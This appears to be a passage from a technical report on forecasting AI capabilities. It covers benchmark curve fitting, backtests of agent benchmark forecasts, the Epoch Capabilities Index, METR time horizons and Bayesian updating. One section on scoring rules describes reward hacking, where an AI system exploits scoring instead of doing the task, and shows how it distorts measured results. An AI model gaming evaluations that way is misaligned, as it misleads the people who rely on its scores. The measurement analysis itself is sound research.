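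The same problem occurs in reverse near 100%, and faulty questions make it worse. A score of 93% has log odds of 2.6 if the highest possible score is 100%, but 3.8 if faulty questions limit it to 95%. With b = 1, that gap is equivalent to a more than tenfold difference in compute. Guessing raises the lowest expected score to about 25% on questions with four options.

Scores on new benchmarks tend to be on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard these benchmarks are, because few models have done well on them yet. A forecaster who relies on these estimates would predict high scores later than they occur.

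The exact shape of the curve often can't be determined from the data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares a logistic curve, a straight line and a Gompertz curve, which is also S-shaped but approaches its ceiling more slowly. The comparison uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models. For the best scores over time on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the AIC is 16.7 for the logistic, 16.8 for the Gompertz and 29.6 for the line. For the general knowledge test MMLU, even the line is close, at 27.0 against 25.9 for the logistic. The fits use only eight data points for GPQA Diamond and seven for MMLU.

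### Total scores and single tasks

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen tested how well training compute predicts benchmark scores. He fitted curves to the results of publicly available models from several families on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), he found that compute predicts aggregate performance but not performance on individual tasks. Ho and colleagues report that he also found forecasting especially hard before a score reaches the steep part of the curve.

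A simple example shows why total scores are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. Suppose the score on each task rises from 10% to 90% over one order of magnitude of compute, and the midpoints of the tasks are spread evenly over five orders. A forecaster who misjudges one task's midpoint by half an order of magnitude may predict 50% when the result is 90%, an error of 40 points. Independent errors in the midpoints mostly cancel in the average. Even if every midpoint is off by half an order in the same direction, the average is off by only about 10 points.

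This is a reason to build a compact model around an average of many tasks. But a decision may depend on whether AI systems can do a single task, such as finding a particular kind of security flaw, and an accurate forecast of the average is little help in predicting when they will be able to do it.

### Replacing compute with latent abilities

Owen's approach treats models from different developers as if they used compute equally well. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, drop this assumption by adding a step between compute and scores:

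$$S_m = \theta_f\log C_m + \nu_f$$

$$\ln\frac{\text{score}_m}{1 - \text{score}_m} = \alpha + \beta^{T}S_m$$

S_m is a short list of abilities for model m. The first equation has its own θ and ν for each model family f, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The second equation is the same for every family, so a forecaster can fit it to all families together.

Ruan and colleagues estimate these abilities, which are not directly observed, by applying principal component analysis to benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Across 77 models from 21 families, the first component explains nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explain about 97%. The first component roughly corresponds to general capability, the second emphasizes reasoning, and the third emphasizes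 programming.

A model's ability can then be expressed as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This is a form of effective compute that uses a model family, rather than a year, as its reference.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicting the scores of 30 larger ones. Other researchers had called some of the test tasks emergent, meaning that performance seemed to jump suddenly at a certain model size. The estimated abilities predicted scores on these tasks much better than compute did, even when the smaller models performed only slightly above chance. This partly addresses the concern about the flat bottom of the curve, because a model's results on easier benchmarks show how far along the curve it is.

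They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them on 20 models released by September. The curves predicted well, including for Llama 3.1 405B, which was much larger than any model used in the fit. This is better evidence than an ordinary backtest, since they couldn't adjust the curves after seeing the results.

The method can't produce a dated forecast by itself. It predicts a model's score on a hard benchmark from its scores on easier ones, so it needs a model that has already been trained and tested. Predicting from training compute instead works within one model family, but Pimpale and colleagues point out that this misses algorithmic progress between families and would therefore underestimate future scores.

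### Six methods and a backtest

Pimpale and colleagues get a date by forecasting the ability first. Their two-step method uses

$$\text{ability} = c\,x + d, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(e\,\cdot\,\text{ability} + f)}}$$

where x is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute, and c, d, e and f are fitted constants. (The e multiplying ability is one of these constants, not the base of the exponential.) They measure ability either with the first principal component or with the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They also try a one-step version that predicts the score directly from x. Two inputs and three routes make six methods.

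They fit the first step only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) beats. They fit the second step to all models, assuming that frontier models and other models with the same ability get the same score.

The backtest uses 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Pimpale and colleagues sort the models by release date into four equal groups. They fit each method to the first group and predict the second, then fit it to the first two and predict the third, and so on. The table gives the root mean squared error for frontier models, in percentage points:

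| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The extra step improves the forecasts from release dates, but predicting Elo from compute gives the worst results. The extra step can remove noise, but it can also add its own errors.

The ranking is uncertain. There are few frontier models, and some test periods last only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be. It also doesn't include a forecast of no change as a baseline for measuring how much the forecasting models add.

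Some of the scores are suspicious too. Qwen2.5-72B gets 1% on the hardest math problems, while its predecessor Qwen2-72B gets 38%, probably because the test failed to recognize the newer model's answers. Such a score doesn't affect the frontier, but it does affect the second step, which uses all models.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on real software bugs, Cybench uses cybersecurity competition tasks, and RE-Bench uses machine learning research problems. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts. The researchers used release date and Elo rating as predictors because developers rarely publish training compute, while nearly every leading model has an Elo rating.

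They made separate forecasts for agents with a simple set of tools and for the best publicly reported setups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the SWE-bench bugs with their simple tools and 62% with the best reported setup.

Their published data are enough to reproduce the simple forecast for SWE-bench. A line through the seven frontier models rises by about 77 Elo points a year and reaches 1,400 in January 2026. A logistic curve fitted to the 14 models with ratings gives a success rate of 24% at 1,300 points and 54% at 1,400, which matches their published forecast.

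Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best results at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 people surveyed about a year earlier. The nearest comparison for the simple setup is a February 2026 leaderboard on which every model uses only a command line. Claude Opus 4.5 led it with 76.8%, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026).

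| Benchmark | Model forecast | Result | Survey median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best setup | 87% | 80.9% | 88% |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple setup | 54% | 76.8% | None |
| Cybench, best setup | 66% | 82% | 62% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.1 |

Three of the four forecasts were too low, two of them by much more than the 9.5-point error in the backtest. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, so that comparison is rougher. The survey did about as well as the model on SWE-bench and Cybench and much better on RE-Bench. But some respondents already knew about OpenAI's o3, which had raised the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%.

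The simple setup produced the biggest surprise. The original gap between the two setups for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured in log odds, equaled more than a year of progress at the fitted rate. By early 2026, the gap for Claude Opus 4.5 was only about 4 percentage points. Newer models seem to depend less on specialized tools, though the two simple setups were not identical. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method did not account for recent gains from letting models use more compute while answering.

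They also forecast when scores would pass certain thresholds:

| Threshold | Forecast (95% range) | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench 90%, best setup | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | April 2026 |
| SWE-bench 90%, simple setup | January 2028 | By September 2026 |
| Cybench 90%, best setup | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | By April 2026 |
| RE-Bench score of 1 | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) | By the end of 2025 |

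The first date was nearly exact. insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April, although Anthropic had not made that model generally available. There's An AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 the same month. For the simple setup, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports 97% for Claude Opus 5 by September.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench in February, but sources disagree about whether that score counts only first attempts or any success within 30 attempts. According to AI World, Mythos Preview later solved every task on the first attempt, and Anthropic called the benchmark saturated. Cybench can therefore no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

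Errors in SWE-bench and a change in testing also make its result hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and estimates that 5–10% of its problems contain errors. A score of 97% suggests that the best models pass some of the faulty problems, perhaps because they saw the solutions in training. Epoch AI also upgraded its testing setup in February 2026, which raised scores significantly, so combining its old and new results produces a jump that isn't due to better models.

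While some other forecasts from this period were too low, the scenario *AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-bench. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was still below that at the end of the year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calls progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow.

### Larger and later backtests

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) test compute-based curves on thousands of openly available models. They estimate the score developers can achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute, rather than the average score. For each benchmark, they fit a logistic curve, with an adjustable floor and ceiling, that about 98% of models score below.

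Ordinary squared error would put the curve through the middle of the data, so they use a smoothed version of the pinball loss:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 0.98\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ 0.02\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

Here y is a model's score and q is the curve's value at that model's compute. A score 10 points above the curve adds 49 times as much to the loss as a score 10 points below it, so the fitted curve lies near the top of the data.

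Zhang and colleagues divide the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fit the curve to one period and test it on the next. They measure coverage error, the difference between 98% and the actual share of new models below the curve. The average error is 2.2 percentage points for the logistic curve, 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. The logistic curve also has about 21% lower pinball loss than the flat line.

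That improvement is useful but modest, and the test is easier than forecasting the frontier. It includes only new models whose compute falls within the range of the earlier ones, so the curve is never extrapolated to larger training runs. Most test periods also last just three months.

Coverage error stays within 2 points on four of the six benchmarks, but compute alone is not enough to predict scores on hard math problems, where too many new models score above the old curve. When Zhang and colleagues tested another 2,400 models released through March 2026, math was again the main exception.

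A separate fit uses model size instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the achievable math score rises from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro it rises from 15% to 52%. Some of the increase may come from compute, because developers now train small models on much more text. But a math forecast needs a term that changes over time.

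*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tests whether the latest score predicts the next one better than the average of all past scores. Each forecast uses only data from earlier periods. Using the latest score instead of the average reduces the mean absolute error by about a third for yearly forecasts and about a fifth for monthly ones. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the reduction is 45%.

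The historical average is a weak baseline when scores are rising. If scores of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% are followed by 50%, the average of the first four is 25 points too low, while the latest of them is 10 points too low. Repeating the latest score is a better minimum baseline for a compact model. In the monthly test, all the time series methods beat it.

### Release date or compute

Whether compute or release date works better depends on which models a forecaster wants to predict. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for all models instead of only the frontier, the error was 10.2 points using compute and 14.6 using release date. Developers release small and large models in the same month, and a forecaster can't tell them apart by date.

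Release date predicts the scores of frontier models better than training compute does in both two-step methods. The best model of a given month benefits from recent algorithmic improvements as well as a large training run, and its release date reflects both. Compute reflects only the size of the training run, so a compute-based forecast increasingly underestimates scores as algorithms improve.

The release date is also always available, while training compute often is not. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 AI systems and found no public compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including all those from 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. The companies that stopped publishing compute often have the most capable models, so a curve fitted to the systems with compute estimates may not describe the frontier.

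Release dates don't cause progress, so a model based on them can't represent a change in the causes. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a line fitted to release dates captures the combined growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency, but not how much comes from each. The forecast stays accurate as long as both growth rates stay the same, even if the forecaster doesn't know them.

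Suppose compute growth halves in January 2026. The SWE-bench model above still adds 77 points over the next year and predicts 76% for January 2027 with the simple setup. If compute drove half of past progress and efficiency keeps improving as before, the gain should be about 58 points and the forecast 72%. If efficiency growth also halves, as it eventually would in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the gain should be about 38 points and the forecast 66%.

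All three cases fit past scores and release dates equally well. To choose between them, a forecaster needs separate estimates of compute growth and of how much that growth contributes to progress. A detailed model can supply a prior for that contribution, but the date-based model has no parameter for it.

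## Turning benchmark results into a yearly capability series

A forecast that relies on one benchmark stops being useful once the best AI models solve nearly all of it, as happened to Cybench in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, so its series can continue when models solve nearly all of some of them. Ho and colleagues published the method in December 2025, and Epoch AI has since changed how it fits the method's equation.

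### One equation for every benchmark

The index explains the score of model m on benchmark b with the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and the benchmark's slope α:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. This is the logistic curve from the previous section with an estimated capability in place of compute. The approach comes from educational testing, where item response theory lets testers compare students who took different exams.

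Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. If the best models gain 14 points a year, they cover that range in 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. WeirdML's shallower slope means it takes longer to saturate but is worse at separating similar models.

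Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the method depends on models that were scored on several of the same benchmarks. The fit used no release dates or compute figures, so the steady rise of the capability estimates over time is a result rather than an assumption.

### Two models and two benchmarks

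Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one. Model B comes out later, is tested only on the hard benchmark, and scores 60%. Assume both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is set to 0.

The log odds of 90% are 2.20, so A's capability is 2.20. The log odds of 20% are −1.39, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 2.20 + 1.39, or about 3.58. The log odds of B's 60% are 0.41, so B's capability is 3.58 + 0.41, or 3.99. B is 1.79 units ahead of A, and the equation predicts that it would score 98% on the easy benchmark it never took.

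A links the two benchmarks because it has results on both. Without its result on the hard benchmark, any difficulty for that benchmark would fit the data equally well, and we couldn't tell how far B is ahead of A.

These three scores can't determine the slopes. If the hard benchmark's slope were 0.5, the same results would put B 3.58 units ahead of A, twice as far, and B's predicted score on the easy benchmark would be 99.7%. Giving B the easy benchmark would help, but distinguishing 98.2% from 99.7% takes several hundred questions.

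### Why the zero and unit are arbitrary

Adding 100 to both capabilities and both difficulties in this example changes none of the predicted scores, because only C − D matters. Doubling all four numbers and halving the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. Benchmark scores can't determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them.

Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI rescales the results linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two models score 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so one original unit is worth about 24 ECI points. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16).

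### How much one score reveals

Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a probability distribution instead of a single value. It assumes that scores are noisiest in the middle of the range:

$$\text{sd(score)} = 2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise at 50%. Dividing by the steepness of the logistic curve, αμ(1 − μ), gives the approximate error in capability if a forecaster has only this one score:

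$$\text{sd}(C) \approx \frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

With σ_b at 0.1, a score of 50% on ARC-AGI gives a standard deviation of 1.9 ECI points, and a score of 50% on WeirdML gives 5. A score of 98% on ARC-AGI gives 6.8, because the curve is flatter there. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

The calculation leaves out the error from reducing capability to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on the image-based benchmark GeoBench, while Gemini models tend to do the opposite. Adding more coding benchmarks would therefore raise Claude's scores relative to Gemini's. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

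Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open-weight and closed models.

The ECI is also a poor substitute for the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 has about twice the horizon of GPT-5, although both score 150 on the ECI. Ho and colleagues did find that the two measures correlate, with an R² of 0.85, and Epoch AI says 5 ECI points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon when the index launched. A forecaster who wants both measures should treat them as separate observations, each with its own error.

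### The frontier from 2023 to 2026

The table shows the highest score reached by the end of each year, from data published by Epoch AI that run into August 2026.

| By the end of | Best model so far | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Early August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

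The trend in yearly gains can depend on whether a model comes out just before or just after the new year. The frontier gained 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025, an apparent slowdown, with OpenAI releasing o1 on December 17, 2024. If o1 had come out three weeks later, the 2024 value would have been o1-mini's 136.6, and the gains would have been 10.5 and 18.4 points, a sharp acceleration.

One value a year is a bad summary of a frontier that moves in jumps. A forecaster can avoid most of the problem by fitting a line to all the record-setting models, or by interpolating between them and using the value for December 31.

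### What ten times as much compute adds

To use the ECI in a model of effective compute, a forecaster needs to know how many points a tenfold increase in effective compute adds. Ho and colleagues estimate this from three families of Llama models, assuming that models in the same family differ in compute but not in algorithms. Converted to ECI points, their estimates range from 7 to 11 per tenfold increase and average about 9. The earlier example, in which a tenfold increase added 10 points, was therefore about right.

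They then calculate that the frontier improves by about 0.3 units a year, or 7 ECI points, beyond what compute explains. This means the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, it adds another 6.4 points. The total of 13.5 points is close to the observed growth, but this is weak confirmation because the 7 points are what was left over after accounting for compute.

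The estimate for algorithms is very uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly fall in the compute needed, and Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold fall. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. Across all three families, the plausible values range from no improvement to 50-fold.

### Evidence that progress sped up in 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the frontier and found the bend in April 2024. Growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, or by a factor of 1.95, just under the factor of 2 they had chosen as the threshold for an acceleration. Epoch AI later reported growth of about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterward. Its data go back to December 2021, but it considers values from before 2023 very uncertain.

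A bend like this can appear by chance. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. If a forecaster initially thinks an acceleration is 50% likely, and the method always detects real ones, a positive result would raise that probability to only 72%.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from math benchmarks, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. The researchers backtested eight kinds of curve, adding one observation at a time. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months.

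On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line forecast best. The researchers suggest that recent training methods raise scores less on this benchmark because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools. They also have only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so they could have missed a change.

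The three positive results are less independent than they look, because all three measures rely heavily on programming and math. Developers can check answers in these areas automatically, which makes it easy to train models on them. Capabilities in other areas may not have accelerated as much.

Several accelerating curves also did nearly as well as the two lines, so the evidence for an acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate. Epoch AI's two lines rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. A single line from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 rises about 11 points a year. One year after Claude Fable 5, the 14-point and 11-point forecasts differ by only 3 points, about the distance from that model's score to either end of its interval.

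The faster rate would have been hard to predict. Ho and colleagues show that a straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. Every model that set a record after September 2024 was a reasoning model, and the earlier data contained none.

The frontier shows no clear second acceleration in the data to August 2026. It rose by 15 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and by 22 points a year from then to June 2026. This 1.7-fold speedup is fairly close to METR's estimate that the company's progress roughly doubled in speed. Part of the speedup may be catching up, since Anthropic went from 3 points behind OpenAI to slightly ahead.

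### Why old scores change

In June 2026, ProPakistani reported ECI scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the August data, the scores are 162.5 and 161.7. The gap between the two models is about one point in both versions, but a forecaster who compared the June score for GPT-5.5 Pro with the August score for Claude Fable 5 would get a gap of 2.5 points.

One cause of such changes is the choice of reference models. In the paper's units, a model with a capability of 3.00 has an ECI of

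$$130 + 20 \times \frac{3.00 - 1.81}{2.65 - 1.81} = 158.3$$

If new results raise GPT-5's estimate from 2.65 to 2.70 and change no other estimate, GPT-5 still scores 150 by definition, but the other model's score falls to 156.7. The estimated growth of the whole frontier falls by about 6%, although no AI model has changed.

The reference models have no uncertainty intervals on the ECI scale, so any error in the measured distance between them carries over to the scores of all the other models. As a result, scores far above GPT-5 will tend to be too high or too low together. A forecaster who treats them as independent observations will be too confident about the level of the frontier.

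The definition of a model can also change. An older Epoch AI table has a separate row for each setting of a model and lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8 on its high setting. The later table has one row per model and lists GPT-5 nano at 141.1.

Indices that average a fixed set of benchmarks can shift much more. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes three versions of the Artificial Analysis index within about a week. GPT-6 Astra's score went from 61 to 55 to 53, and Claude Fable 5.1's went from 66 to 57 to 53. Artificial Analysis had added harder tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, which the best models had saturated. Joining scores from the first version to scores from the third would make AI appear to have become much less capable in a week.

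### Linking two versions of METR's tasks

METR's time horizons have a similar problem, because METR replaced its first set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, with a larger one, 1.1. Costa compared the results for seven AI systems that METR had measured with both. His audit of the public record is an independent preprint and uses a selected sample of systems, so its percentages don't describe all AI models. He fitted

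$$\log_2 H_{\text{new}} = a + \beta\,\log_2 H_{\text{old}}$$

and got a β of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. If the new tasks had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, β would be 1. Instead, a doubling on the old tasks corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones.

Switching to the new tasks therefore raises a fitted growth rate by about a fifth. Dividing METR's earlier doubling time of 109 days by 1.206 gives 90 days, close to the 89 days METR found with the new tasks. Dividing by the ends of Costa's interval instead gives 107 and 78 days.

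Joining the two series without an adjustment is worse. Suppose both sets of tasks give one AI system a horizon of 15 minutes. A system with a four-hour horizon on the old tasks would then have a horizon of about seven hours on the new ones. Switching to the new series at that point would add 0.8 doublings of false progress.

Seven systems are too few to measure the link well. Leaving out one system at a time gives values of β from 1.13 to 1.28, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in scale would take about 31 shared systems. He also treats the old horizons as exact, but noise in them would normally bias the estimate downward, so the true β may be higher.

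For benchmarks scored in percentages, the relationship between them also depends on the scale. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and the slope is 0.98 in log odds, 1.31 in raw scores and 1.98 in logarithms of the scores. The ECI allows each benchmark its own slope, so the slope doesn't have to be 1, but the relationship does have to be a straight line in log odds, and six systems are too few to show whether it is.

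### Missing compute and shared errors

Costa has only seven complete systems. All 35 open-weight systems have compute estimates but no METR horizon, while most of the closed systems lack a compute estimate. Collecting more data of the same kind on open-weight systems would therefore add no points to a fit of horizon against compute.

Filling in the missing values from the historical trend in compute doesn't help. The filled-in values depend only on the release date, so the fit has the same weakness as one based on release dates.

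The ECI also covers open-weight models, so it offers far more pairs of compute and capability values. A forecaster can use these to estimate how capability rises with compute, as Ho and colleagues did with Llama. Applying that estimate to the frontier still requires assuming that closed developers gain about as much capability from extra compute as open-weight developers do.

Costa's other finding is that 52 of the 71 main quantitative results in his record, or 73%, come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. He calculates that the whole record is worth about 1.85 equally used sources. Results from one program can share an error, for example if its human time estimates are too high, and averaging doesn't remove it. If each of n results has its own error with standard deviation s and they share an error with standard deviation c, the error of their average is

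$$\sqrt{c^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

With 52 results, an independent error s of 30% in each and a shared error c of 20%, the error in the estimated level is 20%. Treating the results as independent would give 5%. A shared error that stays constant doesn't affect the growth rate, so it is mainly a problem when a program changes its tasks or scoring, which can change the shared error.

### Ceilings and scoring rules

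Costa's timeline of METR's measurements and other benchmarks includes corrections, measurement ceilings and cases of reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Each of these can change a system's recorded result even if the system stays the same.

METR's measurements had a ceiling of about 16 hours in May 2026. A forecaster can record a result at the ceiling as "at least 16 hours". Suppose one forecasting model predicted 12 hours and another predicted 40, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm. Treating the result as exactly 16 hours favors the 12-hour prediction by 4.5 to 1, whereas treating it as a lower bound favors the 40-hour prediction by 3.4 to 1.

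The measured time horizon depends on how evaluators count reward hacking. Suppose an AI system attempts 100 tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves 40 properly, exploits the scoring on 20 and fails the other 40. The success rate is 60% if the exploits count as successes, 50% if they are left out and 40% if they count as failures. If the log odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the 50% horizon is 13, 8 or 5 hours, respectively.

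This range comes from the choice of rule rather than from a small sample, so more testing does not reduce it. A forecaster should apply the same rule every year or include the spread between rules in the observation error.

### What a usable yearly record would need

The best protection against changes in a test is to run the same group of AI systems on both the old version and the new one. Costa suggests using open-weight systems. Their developers can't withdraw them once people have copies, and their training compute is usually known, so they would also help connect compute data to capability data. The group should cover the whole range of scores, because the slope of the relationship between old and new scores is hard to estimate from systems of similar ability.

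Each test also needs a fixed budget of attempts, tools and computing power. OpenAI's Pro models use more computing power on each answer. GPT-5.2 Pro has an ECI 1.8 points above GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro is 3.0 points above GPT-5.5, a gap equal to two or three months of progress at the frontier. If developers keep raising the budget, a single series will mix gains from better models with gains from larger budgets. Costa recommends measuring performance at several budgets, which would let a forecaster separate the two.

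Each release of the data should have a date and version number and stay available after the next one appears, as the climate calibrations do. A forecaster could then refit the model to the latest release while scoring last year's forecast against the data that existed at the time. Comparing releases would also show how large revisions usually are, which helps in setting the observation error.

The record should include uncertainty for the differences between systems as well as for each score. The intervals for GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5 correspond to standard deviations of about 1.3 and 2.0 points. The 7.4-point gain between them has a standard deviation of 2.3 points if the errors are independent, or 1.6 points if they have a correlation of 0.6. Publishing the joint draws from the Bayesian fit would let a forecaster calculate this standard deviation instead of guessing the correlation.

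## A worked example: fitting and updating a compact AI model

A very small compact model can relate yearly growth in the ECI to growth in effective compute:

$$g = a(c + s)$$

Here g is the number of ECI points the frontier gains in a year, and a is the number of points that a tenfold rise in effective compute adds. The variables c and s are the yearly growth of training compute and of algorithmic efficiency, measured in powers of ten, so tenfold growth is 1 and fivefold growth is 0.70. If a is 10 and, in one year, compute grows fivefold and efficiency fourfold, then the frontier gains 10 × (0.70 + 0.60) = 13 points.

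The model is an illustration, and its prior is invented, because none of the detailed AI models outputs the ECI.

### A prior for yearly growth

The invented prior for *g* is a normal distribution with a mean of 12 points a year and a standard deviation of 4. To derive one from a detailed model instead, a forecaster could run the model several hundred times with different parameter values and record how fast effective compute grows in each run. Suppose it grows by 1.2 powers of ten a year on average (about 16-fold), with a standard deviation of 0.25 across runs. The forecaster then needs a separate estimate of *a*, say 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5.

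If the two are independent, the mean of their product is 12 and its variance is

$$1.2^2 \times 2.5^2 + 10^2 \times 0.25^2 + 0.25^2 \times 2.5^2 = 9 + 6.25 + 0.39 \approx 15.6$$

which gives a standard deviation of about 4. More than half of the variance comes from a, which the detailed model doesn't supply. In this case a better estimate of a would narrow the prior more than a better simulation of AI research.

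The runs should use only information from before the first observation, so that the updates don't count the data for 2024 and 2025 twice.

### Updating on 2024 and 2025

In Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, the frontier gained 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025, which it ended at 155.1.

In the example, each gain has an error with a standard deviation of 3. The published intervals for GPT-4 and o1 imply about that much error for 2024. For 2025, the published intervals imply only 1.5, but the timing of model releases adds some scatter.

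The first update weights the prior by 1/16 and the observation by 1/9, which raises the mean from 12 to 14.9. The second lowers it to 13.9, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The next table repeats the calculation with a narrower and a wider prior.

| Prior standard deviation | Prior's share of the weight after two years | Mean of g | Standard deviation of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 13.2 | 1.5 |
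| 4 | 22% | 13.9 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 7% | 14.3 | 2.1 |

The three means differ by only about one point, so the width of the prior matters little here. That is partly luck, because the prior mean of 12 was close to the average gain of 14.5. With a prior mean of 6, the same three widths would give 10.0, 12.6 and 13.9, so two years of data can correct a badly wrong prior only if it is wide.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

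Adding 13.9 points to 155.1 gives a forecast of 169.0 for the end of 2026. The error in the forecast combines the uncertainty about g with the scatter of a single year, which gives √(1.9² + 3²), or about 3.5 points. The 90% range is 163 to 175.

Epoch AI's own forecast for December 31 is 169.9, with a 90% range of 166.2 to 176.3. It fits a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out, the last of them in June 2026, so it uses about six months more data than the worked example. To get the range, Epoch AI refits the line in each of 500 resampled versions of the index and allows for the scatter of models around it:

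$$F(x \mid t) = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{d=1}^{500} F_{\nu_d}\left(\frac{x - k_d - r_d t}{\sigma_d}\right)$$

F(x | t) is the probability that a record-setting model released at time t scores at most x. For resample d, the line has intercept k_d and slope r_d, and σ_d is the scatter around the line. F_ν is a Student t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution when there are few data points.

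Constant growth of 13.9 points a year would put the frontier at about 164.5 on September 3, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra's score is 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 167 on Epoch AI's page for the model. Progress was therefore slightly ahead of the forecast, though some of the gap comes from differences between editions of the data, since GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 in Lee's article and 161.1 in the September 1 data.

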